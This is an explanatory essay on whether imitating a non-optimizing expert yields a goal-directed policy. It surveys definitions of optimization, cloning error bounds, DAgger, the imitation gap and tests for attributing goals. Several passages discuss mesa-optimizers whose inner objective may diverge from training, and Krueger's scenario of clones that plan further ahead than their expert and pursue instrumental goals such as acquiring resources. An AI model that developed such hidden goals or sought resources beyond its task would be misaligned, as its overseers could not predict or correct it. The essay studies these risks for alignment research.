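# Does Imitating a Non-Optimizing Expert Produce a Policy That Optimizes Anything?

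## Experts, clones and what "optimizing" can mean

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behavior. Engineers use it for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and language models begin their training with a version of it, predicting human text. The recorded behavior often comes from a person or program with a goal, but a network can also copy a script of fixed rules or a player that moves at random, neither of which compares outcomes. Whether the copy then pursues a goal depends partly on how the copying works and partly on what counts as pursuing one.

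### Policies and two ways to train them

A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what an agent observes. For tic-tac-toe, a policy assigns a move to every board. The policies discussed here are mostly neural networks, which are functions with many weights, written θ, that are adjusted during training. Such a network turns an observation s into a probability π_θ(a | s) for each action a.

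Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the weights by trial and error. The policy acts, the environment returns a numerical reward at each step, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward whatever brought in more reward. It tries to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode of T steps (T is the horizon):

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

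The average runs over episodes that the policy itself generates, so an action's score depends on its consequences. Someone who wants a chess program can give a reward of 1 for a win and let training determine the moves. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that the reward function represents the agent's goal in this framework.

Behavior cloning starts from a recording instead. Somebody or something, the expert, has already acted, and the dataset D holds pairs of observations and actions. Training minimizes a loss that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives in essentially this form:

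$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The clone is a network trained to minimize a loss that falls whenever the network gives more probability to the action the expert took. The loss has no term for what happened next, so a move from a lost game counts as much as a move from a won one. The dataset typically does not include the rewards, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out.

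The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes cloning alongside a second way of using demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior and then finds a policy that maximizes that reward. Cloning does not build in a goal this way, so if a cloned policy has one, there must be another explanation for it.

### Experts, from dice to search

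An expert here is whatever produced the demonstrations, good or bad. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines the expert as one or more proficient agents, but the loss above works the same way whether the demonstrations come from a grandmaster or a pair of dice. How much the expert optimizes while it runs matters more than how skilled it is.

A random player does none. It picks any legal move with equal probability.

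A fixed rule assigns actions to conditions. Matthew Barnett gives a small example in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), for a simulated lunar lander whose landing pad is always red. If red ground lies to the left, the controller runs the left thruster at 45 percent and the right at 50 percent. If it lies to the right, the controller swaps the two settings. If it lies directly below, the controller runs both at 35 percent. Many game bots and factory robots follow longer scripts of the same kind.

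A feedback controller has a target written into it. A thermostat compares the measured temperature with a stored one and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. It can respond to an open window or a cold night without a specific rule for either, and without comparing possible futures. Guided missiles may be similar. Abram Demski suggests in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that a missile can use a simple model of the world to track its target and still compute its course from a formula, without searching over alternatives.

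A planner predicts where possible sequences of actions lead, scores the results and acts on the best sequence. The minimax algorithm does this for board games by assuming that the opponent will always make the best reply. Engineers use model predictive control, which optimizes control inputs over a short future period, applies the first part and then optimizes again.

This classification doesn't rank experts by ability, since a complete lookup table for tic-tac-toe plays perfectly without planning. Of the four, only the planner compares possible outcomes as it runs, so the other three are non-optimizing experts. Engineers often copy planners. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes cloning a predictive controller because the clone runs much faster, and Yang (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, notes that demonstrations in navigation, robot manipulation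 and strategy games commonly come from planning or search. Evidence from those clones doesn't necessarily apply to clones of a script.

### Four senses of "optimizing"

When someone calls a policy an optimizer, they may mean any of these:

1. An optimization process produced it.
2. Assuming a goal predicts its behavior well.
3. It represents a goal internally.
4. It searches over options as it runs.

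Every trained network meets the weakest of these conditions, since gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss, is an optimization process. Even a clone of a random player qualifies, because gradient descent optimized it to match that player's distribution of moves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes for, using the example of a bottle cap. People have refined bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap runs no optimization algorithm.

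Predicting behavior from a goal is an old idea, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous as the "intentional stance", and researchers have since built numerical measures on it. Without restrictions on the goal, even a brick counts as an optimizer because, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, anything maximizes an objective that awards 1 for doing what it does anyway and 0 for everything else. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a subtler problem. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random serves the goal of finding cheese as well as any other behavior could. So the goal has to be something the policy can affect, and it should be simpler than a list of the policy's actions.

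Calling a policy an optimizer should also predict something new. Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), compares a minimax player of tic-tac-toe with a lookup table that gives the same moves, so no ordinary game can distinguish them. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly because it takes the rules as an input, while the table keeps making moves that suited the old rules. Abel and Ho describe a similar test in which psychologists move the water in a maze and see whether a rat soon stops running to the old place. A rat that keeps going there is acting from habit.

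Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Ned Block have held that a system has a goal only if it represents that goal internally, however it behaves. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, turn that into three conditions. The internal state must form before the action, allow different means in different settings, and last while the action is under way. In a coding model they found 122 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, whose output encoded the next sub-task before the model began to write it. When they transplanted that encoding into a program in another language, the model usually wrote the same operation there. This is good evidence that a network can hold a goal, but it is no evidence of search, because a model can commit to a next step without comparing it with any other.

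Applied to the experts above, the four senses come apart:

| | Optimization produced it | A goal predicts its behavior | Holds a goal inside | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | No | No | No | No |
| Lander script | Yes, through its programmer | Only while the pad is red | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, through its engineers | Yes | Yes, a stored temperature | No |
| Minimax player | Yes, through its programmer | Yes, even under new rules | Yes | Yes |

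The thermostat's third entry is less certain than it looks, because *Selection vs Control* raises the possibility of thermostat-like systems in which no single part represents the target. For example, a metal strip might bend as it warms and happen to break the circuit at 20 degrees. It would keep the room just as warm as a thermostat that does represent its target, and the goal "keep it at 20" would predict the heating just as well, but no part of the device would represent 20 degrees.

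Suppose a programmer wrote the lander script's three rules to land the craft on its pad. That purpose guided the choice of every number in the script, but it appears nowhere in the script itself. If the pad were painted blue and a nearby crater red, the script would steer competently into the crater. An observer who had thought its goal was to reach the pad would have to change that goal to "go to red". Barnett actually imagined RL arriving at these rules, but the point still holds because a programmer's purpose and a reward function can produce the same three rules. A clone of such a script copies a product of optimization, even though the script itself doesn't optimize anything.

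### The mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues combine the last two senses in their definition. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*), the training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the objective inside the network is the mesa-objective. The idea matters for safety because the mesa-objective may differ from the objective used in training.

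The definition deliberately depends on a system's internal workings rather than its behavior. Evan Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside. Thermostats therefore don't count as optimizers, however well they regulate temperature. Demski objects in his essay that a system could push the world hard in some direction by feedback alone, and the later *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* separates "mesa-search" from "mesa-control" for this reason. Shah doubts that searching implies having a goal, since hardly anyone would say that a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A has one.

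Barnett and Hubinger debated a harder case, an agent whose outer layer is a list of if-then rules but whose subroutines can be arbitrarily powerful. In a comment on Barnett's post, Hubinger called this ordinary optimization with a switch statement that selects the objective, and doubted that rules without search could ever be robustly capable. Barnett replied that describing a calculator as maximizing the chance of its own outputs teaches us nothing about calculators. Barnett's argument is stronger for simple scripts, because the lander's behavior follows from three lines and an objective adds nothing to the explanation. For a large network, the dispute can't be settled without examining the network's internals.

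### Does copying a planner produce a planner?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued that imitating a non-optimizing expert probably does produce a policy that optimizes something. A flexible model with a reasonable preference for simple solutions, trained to imitate human decisions, should come to approximate the process behind those decisions, which involves planning. Because the approximation will not be exact, the clone's planning may be faulty, and it could adopt instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that the human never had. Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited horizon or with a bounded utility function, and a clone that learns the planning without that limit.

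The argument that a clone may plan further ahead than its expert is strongest when both would produce the same recorded actions. Suppose an expert looks five moves ahead and every recorded task ends within five moves. A planner with that limit and a planner with none would choose the same actions, so their cloning loss would be identical. The limit is one more detail for the network to encode, so a preference for simplicity favors leaving it out. The difference would appear only on longer tasks. Krueger has also suggested that a network might suddenly learn to plan in general during training and learn the human restrictions only afterwards, which would make it dangerous in the interval. Hubinger and colleagues give a separate reason to expect planning, which is that predicting people may require something like human judgment inside the predictor, including motives.

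Krueger was unsure how much this matters and acknowledged that small imitation errors may be harmless, that a human may act on context the clone lacks, and that designers could choose model families that rule out planning.

The reply is that a clone is only as goal-directed as what it copies. Unlike a person, who gets better at reaching their own ends as they become more capable, a clone gets better at resembling the same, unimproved person. Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the fullest defense of this position in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they respond to Krueger's argument by name. They argue that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like unlimited optimization, so the data are strong evidence against the hypothesis that an unlimited planner produced them. Even if all the recorded actions in a few contexts happen to be optimal, a predictor still has to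 fit the whole dataset, and "human-like" is a simpler theory than "human-like everywhere, except optimal in contexts A, B and C". If a small edit would correct a slightly wrong process, Cohen and Hutter expect training to make it.

They add that a clone might well contain a planning subroutine, because it needs one to predict a person who plans, but that the subroutine's output is then part of the prediction. Somebody would have to show how that output comes to direct the whole network toward goals of its own.

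The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cohen and Hutter set out to refute extinction scenarios, and they accept that a good imitator of humans may reproduce ordinary, slightly lazy human planning. The two sides still disagree about the size and direction of the error. Here Cohen and Hutter rely on the breadth of human data, which is full of people stopping early and settling for less. A narrow recording from a robot controller lacks this protection, because an engineer could easily and accidentally collect a thousand tasks that all finish within the controller's horizon.

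### What each side predicts when the expert does not plan

A recording of an expert's actions does not show how the expert chose them. If Shah's minimax player and lookup table make the same moves, their recordings are identical, and the same training on either produces the same clone. So "recovering the expert's process" can only mean finding some compact process that produces the expert's actions. Planning is one candidate, and how good a candidate it is depends on the actions.

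The best a clone of the random player can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, and Hubinger and colleagues expect no benefit from compression when the training data are noise. Both arguments therefore predict a clone without a goal. They predict the same for a clone of the lander script, because three if-then rules are shorter than any planner with a model of gravity and thrust. A clone of the thermostat should regulate temperature, so we can predict its behavior from a goal about as well as we can predict the thermostat's. If the recordings include many different settings, the clone also has to use the setting it receives, but neither argument gives a reason to expect it to search.

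Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when search does pay. Suppose that an environment comes in N kinds of instance, each needing a completely different policy. Training has a total budget P of optimization power, measured in bits. It can spend f(x) of that on building a network that does x bits of optimization for itself in each instance, and must spread the rest over all N. The best x maximizes

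$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N. More search is worth building until one more bit of it takes N bits of training, so the more varied the environment, the more it favors search over fixed habits. The model concerns performance at a task, and its inventors admit its assumptions are questionable, but it carries over roughly to imitation. If an expert follows one short rule everywhere, N equals 1, and the benefit of search in a single case has to justify all the training it requires.

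An imitator could develop inner search for a reason unrelated to the expert's planning. Cohen and Hutter attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky the argument that very good prediction may require choices about where to direct attention, and that those choices serve the goal of accuracy. They answer that a subroutine with that goal must understand the outside world well enough to predict people, but need not model how its own actions could affect that world, since its job ends when it outputs the prediction. The worry barely applies to a simple scripted expert, because predicting it requires so little work.

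The real disagreement is about experts that follow long rules. Suppose an expert walks through one complicated maze by replaying a stored list of turns. The list is long, while a general procedure for finding paths is fairly short. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore find the general procedure, even from a single maze. The clone would then plan, although its expert never did. A preference for quick computation would instead favor memorized turns. The origin of the list also matters, because the turns compress into "find the exit" only if a person or an earlier search chose them for that purpose. Random turns would not compress at all. If a clone is only as goal-directed as its expert, this clone should act like the list. One can test this by giving the network a view of the maze and blocking one corridor on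 the route. A clone that found the general procedure will go around the barrier, while one that memorized the turns will walk into it.

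## What the cloning loss pushes a policy toward

In the recorded situations, the cloning loss favors the expert's own behavior, including its mistakes and randomness. The loss alone doesn't determine how a network computes that behavior, because a clone that memorized a maze route and a clone that learned to find paths can have the same loss.

### The expert's action probabilities give the lowest loss

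Take one observation s, and let p(a | s) be the fraction of the time that the expert takes action a when the clone would observe s. The average loss at s splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \underbrace{-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the expert is, and changing the clone doesn't affect it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is therefore lowest when the clone takes each action exactly as often as the expert does, given what the clone can observe.

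Suppose an expert at a fork goes left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent, and the prize is always on the left. A clone with the same 70–30 split has an average loss of 0.61. A clone that goes left 90 percent of the time would collect more prizes, but its loss is 0.76, so training pushes it back toward 70 percent. If the expert instead picks uniformly at random among four legal moves, the clone's lowest possible loss is log 4, about 1.39, and any preference among the moves raises it.

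This calculation doesn't involve reward, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) doesn't assume that the expert is optimal. An RL policy can raise its score by reaching better situations, but a clone can't lower its training loss by steering toward situations where the expert is easy to predict, because its actions during training don't affect what it sees next.

Cloning still copies where the expert's behavior leads. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, factor the probability of a whole episode τ, which in the notation used here gives:

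$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The environment's contribution to an episode's probability doesn't depend on the policy's weights θ, so minimizing the summed loss means choosing the weights that make the recorded episodes most probable. If every recorded episode ends at the exit of a maze, an accurate clone's episodes will end there too, although the loss has no term for exits.

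### From errors per step to errors per episode

Real clones don't reach the minimum, so it matters how much a small error costs. Suppose that at each step the clone's action probabilities differ from the expert's by ε, on average over the states that the expert visits. The difference here is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a 69–31 split is 0.01 away from a 70–30 split. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, four steps lead to a bound on the difference in return:

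1. Start the expert and the clone in the same state with the same luck, and let their random choices coincide as often as their probabilities allow. In a state where their probabilities differ by 0.01, they then choose different actions 1 percent of the time.
2. As long as they have always agreed, they are in the same state, and it is a state that the expert reaches by itself. The chance that they first disagree at any particular step is therefore at most ε.
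3. Over T steps, the chance that they ever disagree is at most εT. This is also a limit on the total variation between their distributions of whole episodes.
4. Episodes without a disagreement have equal returns. In the others the returns differ by at most T, so the expected returns differ by at most εT × T = εT².

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a quadratic bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Around the same time, Syed and Schapire used a similar argument in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* for any expert, good or bad, deterministic or random. Their main theorem has √ε instead of ε because it covers clones that must always choose the same action in a given state, which makes a random expert hard to copy.

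For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most a tenth of the episodes differ, and the expected returns differ by at most 10 points out of 100. For ε = 0.01, where the clone agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time, the bound is 100 points, which is the entire range, so it provides no guarantee.

Such a clone won't necessarily fail, but it can lose a lot. Imagine a narrow bridge, 100 steps long, that gives one point for each step and no way back up after a fall. The expert never falls and scores 100. A clone that steps off with probability 0.001 at each step averages about 95 points, and at probability 0.01 it averages about 63. When errors are rare, the loss is about half the bound, and doubling the length of the bridge roughly quadruples the loss.

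### The same bound holds for every goal

The argument used only the range of the rewards, so a small ε limits the difference in return for every reward function with that range, including those nobody considered during training. Because episodes that coincide have equal returns, the clone can be neither much better nor much worse than its expert. Published theorems usually state only that it is not much worse, since that is what engineers worry about.

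Suppose the expert is a random walker on a grid, with T = 100 and ε = 0.001, and we score it on any goal, such as staying near the northeast corner. If the walker averages 12 points, the clone averages between 2 and 22. An agent trying to stay near the corner might score 80. The clone's average is also within 10 points of the walker's for staying on black squares or keeping away from walls. An accurate clone that starts where the walker started is about as bad as the walker at any goal, so we can't predict its behavior well by assuming it pursues a goal that the walker serves badly.

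The small remaining error favors some goals over others. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a converse that Foster and colleagues proved. For any two policies, there is a reward function on which their returns differ by as much as a measure of distance between their episode distributions, up to a constant factor. If a clone steps north slightly more often than the walker, it beats the walker at going north. But an observer would have to choose this goal after seeing the error, much as one could choose an objective that a brick already maximizes. εT² also limits how well the clone can do at it.

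These results concern only the policy's behavior. The bound would still hold for a network that ran an elaborate search, discarded the result and output even odds.

### Ways around the quadratic bound

Plain cloning can lose so much because a clone that makes a mistake may reach states it wasn't trained on. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a clone on the expert's recordings. Then the clone acts for itself, and the expert labels each state the clone reached with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labeled states to the dataset, retrains the clone on all the data, and repeats.

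The resulting difference in return is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can reduce the return if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε now measures the error on states that the successive clones reach. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, the difference is at most about 2 points, whereas plain cloning had no guarantee in this case. The theorem assumes that the expert can answer questions over many rounds, that some policy in the learner's class can fit all the answers, and that the loss is strongly convex and bounded. It also requires mistakes to be recoverable. On the bridge, an early fall loses nearly all the return, so u is about T and the guarantee is again quadratic in T.

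Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A plain clone of a human driver kept falling off no matter how many laps they recorded, because the laps were all alike and never showed the driver recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a plain clone of a planner often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from a distance and its recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

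DAgger changes the states in the dataset, but the target in each state is still the expert's action. A human driver who labels states from a skid adds purposeful behavior that the first recordings lacked. If the expert chooses actions by rolling dice, 10,000 more labels only make the clone imitate random play more reliably.

Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning often needs no such help. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses among |Π| policies using n recorded episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, a clone trained with the log-loss satisfies

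$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible total reward for an episode. The horizon has disappeared. For a million candidate policies, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most 14 percent of R, whether an episode lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The older bound takes ε as given, but a longer episode also contains more evidence against a wrong policy, so the error per step tends to shrink as T grows. Experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed, with no loss of performance at longer horizons.

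The result assumes that the expert's exact policy is among the candidates, that the candidates share their parameters across steps (as ordinary networks do), and that R stays fixed as episodes lengthen. If every step can add a full point, R equals T and the loss can grow linearly with T. A random expert also takes more data to copy, because the error shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Foster and colleagues' bound on the distance between episode distributions also covers random experts. Combined with the argument above, it limits how far the clone can score above or below the expert. With the same million candidates, the clone's score on any goal differs from a random walker's by at most about 18 percent of R after 1,000 episodes, and about 6 percent after 10,000.

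Two results from 2026 explain why asking the expert often helps anyway. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, studied clones too small to represent the expert's policy. Their method, OVI, queries the expert along the learner's own episodes and only has to represent the expert's value function, the expected return after each action. When the student network was much narrower than the expert's, OVI outperformed both plain cloning and DAgger. They also proved that no method can do this from recordings alone without stronger assumptions. However, OVI tries to match the expert's return rather than its actions, so its guarantee no longer holds for every goal at once, only for those whose value functions the network can represent.

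Sriraman and colleagues considered an expert whose recorded actions are noisy, such as a skilled operator whose hand slips in a fraction η of steps. Cloning can match the operator, slips included. But to match what the operator intended, meaning what they would have done without slipping, cloning needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon T once η exceeds roughly 1/T, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. With T = 100 and η = 0.1, only about one recorded episode in 38,000 is free of slips, so the recordings may contain very few of the states that an operator who never slips would reach late in a task. If the learner can query the operator in the states it reaches, the number of episodes grows only polynomially.

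### Continuous actions

Step 1 of the derivation relied on two policies sometimes choosing exactly the same action. That works for chess moves, but steering angles of 12.300 and 12.301 degrees are different actions, so by that measure a nearly perfect driver may disagree with its expert at every step. The outcome then depends on how a small deviation changes over time. If a deviation of 0.001 grew by 10 percent at each step, it would exceed 13 after 100 steps.

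*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such growth can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The proof assumes a smooth, deterministic expert, a clone that is also smooth and either deterministic or subject to simple noise, and a learner that doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't experiment. In the worst case, the clone's error in use, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially in T. The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert, that the data can't distinguish. A clone that imitates well enough in one destabilizes the other.

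More complicated policies can avoid this result. Some execute "chunks" of several actions before taking another observation, while diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also help, even for a simple clone. Cao and Xie found that when actions are rounded into bins, the effect of the rounding error grows at most polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policies change smoothly from state to state.

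Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the first of these remedies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as policies that used chunking, partly because people react late. A demonstrator's current action was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier and harder to predict from the current one. The loss is lowest when the clone matches the expert's action distribution given what the clone observes, so changing the observation changes the policy that training favors, and in these tests an older image led to a better policy.

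### States that the recordings leave out

The εT² bound limits how often an accurate clone leaves the states the expert visits, but not what it does after leaving them. After 100 steps, a random walker on a large grid is typically about 10 squares from its starting point and almost never 50. If the clone is started 50 squares out, its behavior shows only how the network extrapolates. It might keep wandering, stop, or walk steadily north, and the training loss would be the same in all three cases.

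A hidden goal would have to show up in the clone's behavior in states unlike those in the recorded tasks. The every-goal argument doesn't rule out Krueger's clone that plans further ahead than its expert, because ε measures only the clone's error on the recorded tasks. A clone can also go wrong in states that look more familiar if it acts on a cue that merely accompanied the expert's reason for acting.

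One advantage of cloning a random expert is that the clone has to extrapolate in fewer nearby states. A skilled driver's laps cover a thin strip of the track, while a driver who steers at random soon visits the edges.

### Experts that see more than the clone

Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The expert can see the prize and walks to it, scoring 1 every time. The clone sees the same two closed doors in every episode. The expert goes left in half of the recordings and right in the other half, so the loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the clone goes left half of the time, which scores 0.5 on average.

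Suppose there is also a window that shows where the prize is, and each look reduces the reward by 0.1. Given enough exploration, a policy trained on reward will learn to look first, because looking yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 without looking. The expert never uses the window, so the ideal clone gives looking a probability of zero.

This is consistent with the bound. If the state includes the hidden prize, the clone's probabilities differ from the expert's by 0.5 at the doors, so ε is large. But given only what the clone observes, it reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, so more data would not improve it.

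Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, called the difference between the expert's policy and the best copy that a less informed student can learn the "imitation gap". They proved that this best copy is the expert's policy averaged over everything the student can't see:

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a\mid s)\mid o\right]$$

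Here s is the full state and o is the part that the student observes. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and the expert knows which end. The student sees only a short distance, and in its training data the goal is equally likely to be at either end at every position along the way. It learns to step left or right at random until it gets close enough to an end to see it. With ends 10 squares from the start and a view of one square, the expert takes 10 steps and the student takes about 91. A sensible agent without the expert's knowledge would walk to one end and turn back if necessary, taking 19 steps on average.

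The outcome depends on which states the training data contain. If the student learns from the expert's own walks and remembers its last move, it learns that a first step to the right always means the goal is on the right. It therefore picks a direction at random, treats its own step as evidence of where the goal is, and keeps going. If the guess was wrong, it reaches the empty end of the corridor, where the expert never went. The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* describes the same problem in language models. A model that copies a better-informed person asks questions only as often as that person does, guesses what it doesn't know, and continues as confidently as if it had observed the answer. Training on reward discourages this because overconfident policies get less reward, but it requires a reward function that captures what people want.

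According to *RAIL* (2026), the gap closes if the teacher's extra information makes no difference to its action once the student's observation is known. Memory can also help. In the analysis in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, information that only the expert observes does no extra harm if it is already in the history available to the clone. Weihs and colleagues' remedy uses the imitation loss where the student can predict the teacher and a reward-based loss elsewhere, so it brings back the reward that cloning leaves out.

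The cloning loss pushes a clone to infer what its expert knew from any clue in its observations. In the two-door example, if a draft comes from under the door with the prize, a clone that notices it can predict the expert better, so training favors noticing. The loss doesn't push the clone to look for clues, because looking through the window is an action, and cloning favors an action only to the extent that the expert took it. If the expert had been unable to see the prize and had always looked through the window first, the clone would look too and score 0.9.

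Averaging over hidden information destroys less when the expert isn't optimizing. A random player's even odds, for example, stay even. Suppose the lander script from the previous section locates its red pad by radar, while its clone has only a camera and the ground is covered in fog. The clone will use each of the script's three thruster settings as often as the script did in fog, and it will usually miss the pad. It won't hover until the fog clears, because no rule in the script does that.

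## Measuring whether behavior serves a goal

An accurate clone does about as well as its expert at every goal, so any evidence of a goal in the expert's ordinary behavior will also appear in the clone's. Defining what counts as evidence is hard. Finding a reward function that the policy maximizes is not enough, because every policy maximizes some reward function.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

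If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies earn the same return, so all of them are optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and that set always includes the all-zero reward.

That reward doesn't explain why a policy does one thing rather than another, but it is easy to construct one that does. Entropy-regularized RL gives the agent a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to minus the log of the probability with which it chose its action. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and let the reward for action a in state s be log π(a | s). An agent that follows some policy π′ then collects, on average, in each state it visits:

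$$\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\left[\log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \pi'(a\mid s)\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi'\,\|\,\pi\right)$$

The total is highest, at zero, when π′ matches π, so π is the best policy for this reward, whatever π is. For the expert that goes left at a fork 70 percent of the time, the rewards are −0.36 for left and −1.20 for right. Always going left would total −0.36, while the 70–30 split averages −0.61 in reward and adds 0.61 in bonus, for a total of zero.

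Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that infinitely many rewards explain a given policy equally well in the same environment. On a grid with 100 squares and four moves, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, and the policy places only 300 independent constraints on them.

Another test asks whether there is a goal for which the policy is the only optimal one, without any bonus for randomness. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proved that a policy passes this test for some goal and environment exactly when it is deterministic. The random player therefore fails, but the lander script and every other deterministic script pass. They conclude that it is doubtful whether behavior can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

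### A goal and the skill to pursue it

People don't usually assume that behavior is optimal when they attribute a goal to it. They might say that someone wants to win at chess but plays badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this with a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of an agent's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

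Suppose somebody always turns right. Three explanations fit perfectly:

- They like turning right, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They hate turning right, and always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- They have no preferences, and their planner returns "turn right" whatever the reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which goal a policy serves. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. Since running the planner on the reward produces the policy, no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three explanations above adds only a few lines of code to that description, so all three are close to the minimum. An explanation that people would accept has to include more, such as how strongly each bias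 affects each kind of decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that this makes it longer. They prove that reversing both the reward and the planner yields an explanation of nearly the same length, given a reasonable programming language. More data would not help, because the argument holds even when the policy is completely known.

A person who loves turning right and a person who hates it but acts against their own preferences will make the same turns. This ambiguity matters less for predicting behavior than for helping an agent get what it wants, where it matters a great deal because the agent may want the opposite of what its behavior suggests. Practical measures therefore fix in advance a model of how the agent turns goals into actions, then test how well a goal predicts the behavior.

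### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a recorded sequence of actions. A device explanation is a rule from inputs to actions. An agent explanation is a goal, together with the assumption that the system takes a best action for that goal except for occasional errors. The test has four steps:

1. Compute how probable each device rule makes the recorded actions, and average over the rules to get M_d.
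2. For each possible goal, solve for the best actions in every state.
3. Compute how probable each goal makes the recorded actions, allowing for different error rates, and average over the goals to get M_g.
4. Starting from even odds, apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The device rules depended on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it, and the possible goals were the four balloons. The numbers below are negative log-probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

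| Behavior | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

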